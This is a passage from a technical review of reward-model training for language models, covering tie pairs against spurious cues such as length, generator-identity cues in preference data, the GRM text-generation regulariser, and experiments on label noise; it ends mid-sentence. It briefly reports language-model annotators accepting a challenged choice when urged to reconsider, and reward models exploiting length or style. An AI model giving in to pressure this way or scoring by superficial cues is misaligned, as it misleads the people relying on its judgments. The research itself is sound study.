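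Suppose two answers tie and the model scores the longer one 1 point higher. A random label that favours the longer answer widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while one that favours the shorter answer narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Each label is equally likely, so on average training narrows the gap. The average adjustment is zero when the two scores are equal. The weights on core features hardly change, because those features don't differ between the answers.

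In the formula for w_s, ties increase V_ss and dilute the other averages. Moya and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining spurious weight that applies when the spurious features vary equally in all directions. If ties make up 30% of the data, and the spurious features have five times as much variance in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight falls to at most 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or 32% of its former size. With several correlated features, the proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the remaining pull towards the spurious ones.

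Their language-model experiment used DPO, not a reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. True quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven spurious details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had a correlation strength of 0.99 with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The tests kept, removed or reversed this correlation. There were two versions of tie training, both with ties as 30% of the data. In one, the tied hotels had strongly contrasting spurious details. In the other, the spurious details followed quality, so they differed little between tied hotels, which were nearly equal in quality. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

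| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Plus ties with little contrast | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Plus ties with strong contrast | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The two versions of tie training used equal amounts of data, so the extra pairs alone cannot explain the difference of almost 10 points between them in the reversed test. In a separate sweep, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making half the data ties. Making a quarter of the data ties also raised the accuracy of the small scoring network described above from about 25% to about 70% under reversed correlations, but it helped little with small training sets, where estimation error dominated.

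In all these experiments, Moya and colleagues knew the true quality of each answer, whereas developers would have to rely on annotators to say which answers are equally good. Random mistakes in that judgement do limited harm. In a linear simulation, the method still worked when the "tied" answers differed slightly in their core features, but the simulation drew those differences independently of the spurious features. Suppose an annotator overrates length, so that one extra unit of length offsets a loss of 0.2 units of quality. In the annotator's "ties", the longer answer will then be worse by 0.2 units of quality for each extra unit of length. A model that learns to score these answers equally will learn the same trade-off, so tie training can remove only the spurious weight that the annotator doesn't share.

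### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on average if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore study which ties to add in *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up. For the linear model, they calculate how much a small weight on each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features. The effect depends on the gap between the two answers' scores and on how the tie's spurious differences line up with the model's current reliance. Some ties increase that reliance, because the other weights readjust. For small additions, the best choice is to pick the ties with the largest predicted benefit.

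That calculation requires the curvature of the loss and, strictly speaking, knowledge of the spurious features. A simpler rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score every candidate tie with it, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps. If the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, this is the best rule that uses only score gaps.

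In the linear experiments, 100 ties chosen by score gap worked as well as about 300 chosen at random. The follow-up also tested a small reward network trained from scratch. Under reversed correlations, the network was about 7.5 points more accurate with 500 ties chosen by score gap than with 500 random ties, and also more accurate than with 1,500 random ties.

The language-model tests again used DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a revised hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the preferred answer was always the safer of the two, and it usually contained more copies of an emoji than the other answer in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The selection rule that needs less computation did about as well as the full calculation on the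 hotel task and better on the emoji task.

*Selective Tie Learning* built its ties by changing only known spurious details of an answer. When annotators declare the ties instead, a large score gap may mean either that the model relies on a spurious feature or that the annotator overlooked a real difference in quality. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps would then favour those in which the annotator was wrong and the model was right.

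### Answers from a single pair of generators

Some developers avoid annotation by having a larger model write every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family write every rejected answer. According to the "delta learning" hypothesis, such pairs can train a model well if the larger model's answers are sufficiently better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method builds spurious cues into the data.

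Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses which answer is the chosen one from this feature alone, and flips a coin when it doesn't distinguish the answers, will be right with probability

½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time. The formula assumes that the two models write independently, and it holds for any number of pairs. A cue can also exist when the two models' overall averages are the same. Suppose the larger model uses lists 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one in mathematics and 40 points less often in coding. If the two subjects are equally common, the overall difference is zero, but a model that recognises the subject can still guess correctly 70% of the time.

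Length and formatting were often strong cues to which answer was chosen. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs. The figure was 87% for one pair of Gemma 2 models, but 55% in the original dataset, which used many generators and a language model as judge. For two pairs of OLMo 2 models, the chosen answers did not tend to be longer, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features to separate chosen from rejected answers scored 83% for one generator pair and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

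Curci and colleagues then trained models on the data with DPO. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single generator pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. But during training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more reliably on the single-pair data than on the original data. These results fit the idea that the models learned to recognise the generator instead of the better answer.

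The comparison with the original dataset also changes how answers are labelled, since a judge can mark a smaller model's answer as better. Curci and colleagues therefore tested greater variety without a judge, using nine generators ranked by benchmark results. For three of four trained models, the average benchmark gain was higher than with the average single pair. Gemma2-2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, compared with 3.8 on the original data. More generators help because the model that uses lists more often isn't always the one that writes the chosen answer. However, they don't remove a cue that better models share, such as a tendency to write longer answers.

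Labelling by model size also produces wrong labels whenever the smaller model writes the better answer. These errors are systematic, because they all favour the larger model's style. The formula describes the dataset, so a reward model trained on such pairs would be exposed to the same cues. The benchmark losses are evidence only about DPO, because Curci and colleagues did not train a separate reward model.

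## The text-generation loss as a regulariser

Yang and colleagues offer one remedy for both damaged features and spurious cues. They keep the language head that standard reward-model training discards, and continue training it to predict text while the reward head learns to score. In their conference slides, they explain that a frozen backbone keeps its pretrained features but underfits when preference pairs are plentiful, so they wanted to train the whole model without losing the abilities those features provide. The extra loss is a regulariser, a term that limits how training changes the model.

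### Two heads on one backbone

GRM passes a prompt and an answer through the backbone, and two heads read the hidden states. The reward head produces the score, and the language head produces next-token probabilities. Training minimises

total loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

The reward loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, and α is 0.01 by default. The default reward head has two layers. The first turns the hidden state into 1,024 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero, and the second combines them into a score. Yang and colleagues found that an α of 0.001 worked better with a plain linear head. In most experiments, they trained the backbone with LoRA for two passes over the data. The finished model uses only the reward head to score an answer, so it takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model.

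In the standard recipe, the reward loss and the text-generation loss act on different hidden states. The score comes from the hidden state at the final token, while the language head predicts each token of the answer from the hidden states at earlier positions. The losses affect each other because the same backbone weights produce all these hidden states. The language head can also change during training, so the text-generation loss allows the hidden states to move away from their pretrained values as long as the head can still predict text from them.

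GRM's text-generation loss uses the same prompts and answers as its reward loss, so in Kumar and colleagues' linear model it would resist change in the directions that the training data cover, which are the only ones in which features change. In the worked example, the backbone weight b₁ rose from 0.71 to 1.50, and the head stopped growing at 1.33. A penalty that held b₁ near 0.71 would have made the head grow to about 2.83, the correct value.

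### Three versions of the loss

Yang and colleagues tested three text-generation losses, all with β = 0.1. One is the DPO loss, with the original model as the reference. Another drops the reference model, which saves memory:

DPO loss without a reference = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x)])

The remaining version uses only the chosen answer:

GRM's SFT loss = −log σ(β log π(y_c | x))

With a reference model, the DPO loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, because the language head's probabilities still equal the reference's. Without one, the starting loss depends on how probable the two answers are. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −150, then with β = 0.1, β times the difference is −5, the loss is about 5.0, and the adjustment is close to its maximum strength. Swapping the two values gives a loss of 0.007 and hardly any adjustment. Longer answers tend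 to be less probable, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so this version trains hardest on pairs whose chosen answer is longer.

Both DPO versions of the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, so neither guarantees that the model can still generate text. The SFT version falls only when the chosen answer becomes more probable, and Yang and colleagues made it their default after finding it the most stable of the three.

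### How strong the SFT term is

In these formulas, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A chosen answer of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total of −200. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives −20, and −log σ(−20) is almost exactly 20. With a weight of α = 0.01, this term adds 0.2 to the total loss. By comparison, the reward loss starts at about 0.69, because a new head gives the two answers similar scores.

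SFT losses don't usually include a log-sigmoid, but Yang and colleagues added one so that all three versions could use the same α. For a large negative number z, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z, so for answers of ordinary length GRM's SFT loss is almost exactly β times the standard one. An α of 0.01 is then equivalent to a weight of 0.001 on the standard SFT loss. The two forms differ only for very probable answers. At a log-probability of −5, the gradient of the log-sigmoid form is 62% of the scaled standard loss's gradient, and this falls towards 50% as the answer's probability approaches 1. When Yang and colleagues tried the standard loss with a weight of 0.001, it did about as well as their default, as expected from this calculation.

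Even a weight this small rules out severe damage. Suppose training left the language model guessing evenly among 256,000 tokens, about the vocabulary size of Gemma, one of the models in the GRM experiments. The log-probability of the 200-token answer would fall to about −2,490, and the weighted loss would rise to about 2.5. Reducing the reward loss from chance level to zero would offset only 0.69 of that. A slight loss of fluency adds much less to the loss. If the log-probability falls from −200 to −210, the weighted loss rises by 0.01, which early in training is offset by an increase of 0.02 in the score gap. The features can therefore still drift considerably under GRM.

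These figures depend on summing the log-probabilities. Averaging them over the tokens would give the same answer a loss of 0.74, or 0.007 after weighting. The pull on each token would be nearly 400 times weaker, so α = 0.01 would not regularise the model as strongly. Summing also makes an 800-token answer count about four times as much as a 200-token one.

### Deriving the SFT loss from an adversary

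Two papers from May 2024, both about training a policy, gave theoretical reasons for adding an SFT loss to DPO, which others had already done. One of them, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives an example with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only training pair, a is preferred to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once b has probability zero, however probable a is. A policy that gives a and c probability 0.5 each therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though c is the worst answer. Adding an SFT loss on a rules out this policy, because that loss is lowest when a has probability 1.

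Yang and colleagues base their derivation on the other paper, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. The starting point is a reward model r that pays a penalty for whatever the best policy could earn from it:

minimise over r: reward loss(r) + γ · max over π of J(r, π)

J(r, π) = average reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. The policy is an adversary in that it moves towards any answer the reward model overrates. The penalty favours reward models that leave the policy little to exploit, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

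The best policy, π*, has the closed form that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. Rearranged, it states that

r(x, y) − β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β log Z(x)

The right-hand side is the same for every answer to a prompt. The maximum of J is the average of the left-hand side over the answers of π*, so it equals the average of β log Z(x) over the prompts. (Both Cen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues drop the factor β in this line of their derivations, but their final formulas are correct.)

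As it stands, the objective has no minimum. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the penalty without limit and leaves the reward loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on gaps. Cen and colleagues fix the zero point with a calibration policy, π_cal, which is a fixed source of answers whose average score must be zero. Since β log Z(x) does not depend on the answer, they can average the left-hand side over the answers of π_cal instead of those of π*. The average of r is then zero, which leaves

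max J = −β · average over π_cal of log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference model is fixed, so lowering this penalty means making the calibration policy's answers more probable under π*. If those answers are the chosen answers, the penalty is an SFT loss with weight γβ, plus a constant. GRM's default settings correspond to γ = 0.01.

An example with two possible answers shows why penalising high reward makes the best policy imitate the chosen answer. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, and the chosen answer scores 0. If the rejected answer scores −1, the best policy produces the chosen answer 73% of the time and J is −0.38. If the rejected answer scores −2, that probability rises to 88% and J falls to −0.57. With the chosen answer's score fixed, the reward model can reduce the penalty only by lowering the scores of other answers, which makes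 the chosen answer more probable.

Yang and colleagues derive the DPO term by splitting the reward loss into two parts, with weights 1 − α and α. In the second part, they write the scores in terms of π*. The Z(x) terms then cancel, leaving the DPO loss.

### Where the derivation becomes an analogy

The algebra works for any fixed calibration policy. Cen and colleagues call the use of chosen answers a "heuristic choice", and note that using the reference model instead gives a KL penalty. The theory of Liu and colleagues requires only that the dataset cover the answers of the baseline policy, their equivalent of the calibration policy. When developers can collect new comparisons during training, Cen and colleagues reverse the regulariser's sign, which pushes the policy away from the calibration answers so that it explores.

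GRM's training never enforces the zero average, but this does not affect rankings because adding the same constant to every reward leaves their order unchanged. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a similar condition as its regulariser, pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. The paper also explains overoptimisation differently, attributing it mainly to excessive variation in the norms (lengths) of the hidden-state vectors.

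GRM's larger departure from the derivation is to replace π* with the language head, a separate head on the same backbone. In the derivation, the scores determine π* completely. Computing π* would require Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues "relax the relationship". The model can then give an answer a high score and a low probability.

This substitution changes what both terms mean. As long as the link is exact, the DPO term is part of the reward loss written in different notation, so it has no regularising effect. It adds a constraint only once the language head is separate.

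In GRM, the SFT term no longer directly constrains the scores. In the example with answers a, b and c, the term works because probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of a takes probability away from c. Scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so GRM's language head can learn to assign probability 1 to a and 0 to c while the reward head still gives c the highest score. Any protection against overrated answers has to come indirectly, through changes in the backbone.

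Yang and colleagues tested a variant without the language head. It follows the derivation more closely in one respect, because its added loss, −log σ(r(x, y_c)), directly rewards high scores for chosen answers. The variant brought little improvement, but this is a weak test of the adversarial argument because the variant omits Z(x), the part that penalises high scores for other answers. Without Z(x), adding 10 to every score would bring the added loss close to zero without changing any rankings.

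The theoretical guarantees don't carry over to GRM either. Liu and colleagues prove that their policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. They assume, among other things, that

- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a bounded true reward that the reward model can represent;
- the training pairs cover the answers of whichever policy serves as the comparison.

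The guarantee is about the quality of a policy's answers and does not imply that a reward model ranks unfamiliar answers correctly. Randomly flipped labels also violate the first assumption, at least when score gaps are large.

In both papers' theorems, the penalty weakens as data grow, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. Ten times as many pairs would cut γ to about a third. But Yang and colleagues used the same α for 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. They justify the value with experiments, in which accuracy on unfamiliar data was lower at both 0 and 0.1 than at values in between.

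### Telling the two benefits apart

Even if the text-generation loss preserves pretrained features, it may not also prevent overfitting to spurious ones, as Yang and colleagues claim it does. The loss sends no gradient to the reward head, so it can influence the head only through the hidden states. Hidden states that predict text well probably have to represent length and formatting, because the model must predict when a list continues and when an answer ends. A reward head can therefore still learn to score answers by their length when the backbone keeps its pretrained features.

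The text-generation loss might still reduce reliance on cues that correlate with the labels by chance. A dataset of 40,000 preference pairs has 40,000 binary labels, but if each chosen answer is 200 tokens long, it also has 8 million tokens to predict. This extra signal could make it harder for the backbone to memorise individual labels. It would not reduce reliance on a cue that regularly accompanies better answers in the source data.

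Applying the SFT loss to a randomly selected answer from each pair could separate the explanations. Rejected answers are usually fluent text too, so if the benefit comes from preserving features, the random version should work about as well. If the adversarial argument is right, the benefit should depend on using the chosen answers. The test set should include pairs from the training source in which the shorter answer is better. Higher accuracy on those pairs in particular would indicate less reliance on length, while a general improvement on unfamiliar prompts could come from better features alone.

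In the closest existing experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with generic pretraining text, such as web pages and books. This worked about as well with 400,000 pairs but less well with 40,000. The result with 400,000 pairs favours the explanation that the loss preserves features, since generic text contains no information about which answers people prefer. The result with 40,000 is ambiguous, because chosen answers may work better either because people preferred them or because they resemble the texts that the reward model has to judge.

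### Imitating the wrong answers

The default text-generation loss trains the model to imitate the answer labelled "chosen". If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a quarter of the imitated answers are the worse ones. This hardly affects how well the loss preserves features, because the worse answer is usually still good text.

Label noise matters more to the adversarial argument. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally probable under the reference model, and the better one is labelled "chosen" 75% of the time. The SFT loss is lowest when the language model produces that answer 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11. The better answer still has the higher reward, but with correct labels the gap would have kept growing.

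The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses give extra weight to wrong labels, but the SFT loss weights all chosen answers of ordinary length about equally. Using DPO as the regulariser therefore repeats a weakness of the reward loss, which may be one reason the SFT version was more stable. Yang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the DPO term comes from the reward loss itself while the SFT term comes from the adversary.

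Systematic errors are a bigger risk, because the loss trains the model to imitate the style of the chosen answers as well as their content. In Curci and colleagues' single-pair data, where the larger model wrote every chosen answer, GRM's SFT loss would train the backbone on that model's writing alone. The hidden states might then better represent how typical a text is of that model, which the reward head could use as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their noise experiment does not test for this. Applying the text-generation loss to both answers in each pair would remove the one-sided imitation, but the derivation would no longer justify the loss, because the derivation depends on using the chosen answers for calibration.

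## What label errors do to reward models

In theory, random label flips shrink the gaps between scores but keep answers in the right order, provided there are plenty of pairs. Systematic errors can reverse the order no matter how many pairs there are. The damage in practice therefore depends on how many labels in real datasets are wrong, and on which ones.

### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label error rates in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab compares each recorded label with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that example, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

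| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, probably overstates the errors. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Pan and colleagues seem to have counted each answer separately. A chosen answer only has to be better than the other answer in its pair, so it may be worse than a rejected answer to another prompt. A classifier given one answer at a time will often fail to predict these labels even if they are all correct. The three datasets with low figures come with ratings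 of individual answers, which are easier to predict from a single answer.

Cleanlab can also miss errors that follow a pattern, because a classifier can learn them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that manual inspection revealed months after the dataset's release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, shuffled differently for each model. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. They called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on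 that pair's label.

To check whether those labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs. GPT-4's choices matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of the lowest-ranked labels are therefore probably wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as favouring long answers. For pairs with preference strength near zero, the match rate was 54.4%, little better than chance. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and either answer could reasonably be preferred. The chosen answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

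A flagged pair may also reflect a real disagreement, because a good classifier will contradict honest minority views as well as mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random errors, made at the same rate by both groups, that rate would be about 24%. Wu puts the dataset's baseline noise at 10–15%, which is plausible only if much of the disagreement came from real differences of opinion.

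Wu also tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four pairs per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but this is not a label error rate because each swap came after the participant had chosen. Participants who missed a swap also did not always adopt the new answer. Explanations fitted the new answer in 21% of swapped trials and the original choice in 34.5%. Most of the others were too vague to match either. The experiment suggests that many choices were weakly held, or that participants paid little attention to the page.

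Wu also found that the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. That is slightly better than chance, though with about 1,000 choices the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

Language models that replace human annotators have a different weakness, in that they often give in when urged to reconsider a choice. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models with valid data. Annotation does not normally involve challenging the model's choices, so these figures are not error rates either.

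### Flipping labels at random

Researchers can control the error rate by corrupting labels themselves. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Shen and colleagues concluded that reward models are very robust to noise.

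Those percentages look better than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's accuracy without added noise is 70%, random guessing would still achieve 71% of that accuracy. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. If its accuracy without added noise were 70%, its accuracy with noise would be only 55%.

Shen and colleagues also found that noise moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, this partly corrected the original model's overconfidence. The average difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

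Wu's experiment measures how label errors affect accuracy separately from how they affect the size of the scores. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models for one pass over the data. The reward models were based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Wu ran each DeBERTa setup with five random seeds and each Gemma setup with three. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

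DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, which left it above 61%. Swapping half the labels lowered it by 17.4 points, to about chance. Accuracy with no labels swapped was only about 17 points above chance, so swapping 30% removed about a quarter of that margin. Wu nonetheless describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at the moderate rates.

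The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's, fell much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results and found that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and Gemma's halves at 32.6%. Wu attributes the difference to model size, but the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate.

A model that fits noisy labels perfectly also gives smaller gaps between scores, so a halved margin does not necessarily mean that the model has learned anything false. In theory, small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25%, and larger gaps halve at lower rates. If people prefer one answer 95% of the time, the correct gap is 2.9, and a flip rate of about 15% halves it. DeBERTa's margin halved at a flip rate within this range. Gemma's halved at a higher rate, so its scores shrank less than those of a model that fits the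 noisy labels perfectly would have.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise in graded labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,700 comparisons from HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one answer is than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their loss divides the range of possible gaps between two answers' scores into seven intervals, one for each grade, with boundaries learned during training. They replaced some labels with grades drawn at random from all seven, then tested the models on two outside sets of comparisons, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

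A random grade reverses a preference only three times in seven and produces a tie one time in seven. The second column below gives the approximate share of reversed preferences, for comparison with Wu's swap rates. All figures are percentages.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25 | 11 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 21 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
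| 75 | 32 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100 | 43 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Replacing a quarter of the labels left accuracy on RM-Bench level with the clean baseline but lowered it by almost four points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance matches the baseline. In another test, they moved every label one grade up or down, and the results were 84.6% and 64.7%. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it, so this test mainly shows that the model tolerates errors in the strength of a preference.

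### Errors on easy and hard pairs

Real annotators probably make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. Wu therefore swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways, on either the pairs with the largest margins ("easy") or those with the smallest ("hard"). The easy swaps left the reward signal largely intact in both models, but the hard swaps nearly destroyed it. After the hard swaps, DeBERTa and the model trained on the original labels disagreed on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% after the easy swaps and 44% after half of all labels were swapped at random.

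This is surprising because a simple model predicts the opposite. If quality is the only feature and the gaps in quality follow a normal distribution, the widest 30% of gaps make up 58% of the total gap size and the narrowest 30% only 7%. At the start of training, each pair changes the feature's weight in proportion to its gap. Swapping the labels on the widest-gap pairs would reverse the overall update, while swapping them on the narrowest-gap pairs would hardly shrink it.

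Wu's result may arise because pairs are hard when two cues, such as length and quality, conflict. If the longer response is worse in 30 of 100 pairs, swapping those 30 labels makes the labels favour the longer response in all 100 pairs and the better response in only 70. Errors on hard pairs would then do more harm because they teach the model to rely on length rather than quality. Measuring how closely the model's scores track length after the hard pairs are swapped would test this explanation.

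Wang and colleagues divided the HH-RLHF training pairs into ten groups by preference strength and trained a reward model on each group alone. The models trained on the two lowest-strength groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the bottom two groups improved the models trained on them. This seems at first to contradict Wu, who found that swapping labels on low-margin pairs was disastrous.

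The findings are compatible if the studies flipped different pairs. Wang and colleagues flipped pairs with clearly negative gaps, where the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher. Wu describes the hard pairs as ambiguous, which suggests that their gaps were close to zero in either direction and that most of their labels might be right.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also put most label errors on close pairs, but the errors did much less damage. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters scored both answers in 300,000 pairs. In the noisy condition, each label was drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, so a score gap of 0.2 produces a wrong label 45% of the time and a gap of 3 only 5%. Overall, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

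The study trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these pairs and used each to select answers. Without noise, the best true reward that selection could reach grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The same law held with noisy labels but fitted less well. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2% without noise. More data therefore continued to help despite the noise, but the fit alone does not measure how much the noise reduced the reward.

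Wu's hard swaps and these random draws changed similar shares of labels, but more data can reliably correct only the random errors. A random draw never makes the worse answer more likely to win, so the errors average out over many similar pairs. In Wu's experiment, every hard pair got the opposite label. If similar pairs share a cue that conflicts with quality, adding more of them strengthens the reward model's preference for that cue.

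Clear preferences also help in theory. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost by always picking the answer the reward model scores highest. Without any assumption about how clear people's preferences are, reducing the model's squared error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. If the best answer nearly always wins by a clear margin, the bound falls almost in proportion to the squared error.

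### Does noise teach a preference for length?

Yang and colleagues claim that wrong labels push reward models towards spurious features. Wu offers direct evidence from all 17,104 answers in the test set. According to Wu, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, so a model trained on "pure noise" still orders answers by length.

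However, the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the answers. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.22 with 10% and 20% swapped and 0.29 with 30%, then fell to 0.15 with 50%.

The rise in the correlation between length and score, from 0.16 to 0.29, is the better evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim. With unlimited data, random flips would shrink the weights on quality and length by about the same factor and leave the correlation unchanged. But Wu trained for only one pass, and noise slows learning. If the model learns length early and quality late, noisier labels would make length a larger share of its score when training ends. The effect is still modest, since length accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores at a correlation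 of 0.16 and about 8% at 0.29.

Measuring the correlation between length and score over all answers can also mislead, because the loss does not determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. If prompts that call for long answers get higher constants, the overall correlation rises even though no comparison between answers to the same prompt changes. Correlating the difference in length within each pair with the difference in score would avoid this.

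The result with 50% of labels swapped needs a different explanation, because those labels contain almost no information about length or anything else. In a dataset of this size, swapping half the labels at random typically leaves the longer answer winning between about 49.9% and 50.1% of the time. The order that Wu observed must come mostly from something other than people's preferences.

The correlation with length may come from the pretrained backbone. If length strongly affects the hidden states, even a random reward head will give scores that correlate with length. But a random head should favour short answers as often as long ones, so the sign of the correlation would vary between random seeds. Alternatively, training may have amplified a tiny chance imbalance in the labels. Testing an untrained reward model and reporting results for each seed separately would help to tell these explanations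 apart.

A Spearman correlation of 0.39 does not imply a strong preference for length, because the scores in this condition were all close together and a rank correlation ignores how far apart they are. A correlation of this size also leaves most of the order unexplained. But a weak preference can matter when a developer uses the model to pick the highest-scoring answer, since that choice depends only on the order of the scores.

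Afsharrad and colleagues' results also suggest that a model trained on random labels can have consistent preferences. When they replaced every label with a random one, accuracy was 66.8% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench but 39.8% on the safety questions in RM-Bench. The model could not have learned this difference from random labels, so it had probably picked up an arbitrary preference, perhaps for a certain length or style, that happened to match the right answers in one test and the wrong ones in the other.

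### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can change the loss so that the model does not take every label at face value. Write d for the score gap r_c − r_r. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − a:

smoothed loss = −(1 − a) log σ(d) − a log σ(−d)

The loss for a single pair is lowest when σ(d) equals 1 − a. With a = 0.1, that means a gap of 2.2, and widening the gap further raises the loss. This limits overconfidence and reduces the benefit of memorising individual labels. Wang and colleagues found label smoothing especially useful on the pairs with the highest preference strength. When they trained on these pairs alone with the ordinary loss, the loss quickly fell to zero while the model learned surface patterns.

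Label smoothing shrinks the score gaps further, so it does not undo the effect of random flips. The smoothed loss exactly equals the average loss from flipping the labels at an additional rate a.

A flip-corrected loss tries to recover the gaps that correct labels would have produced. Suppose labels flip at random at a known rate ε, below one half. One correction is

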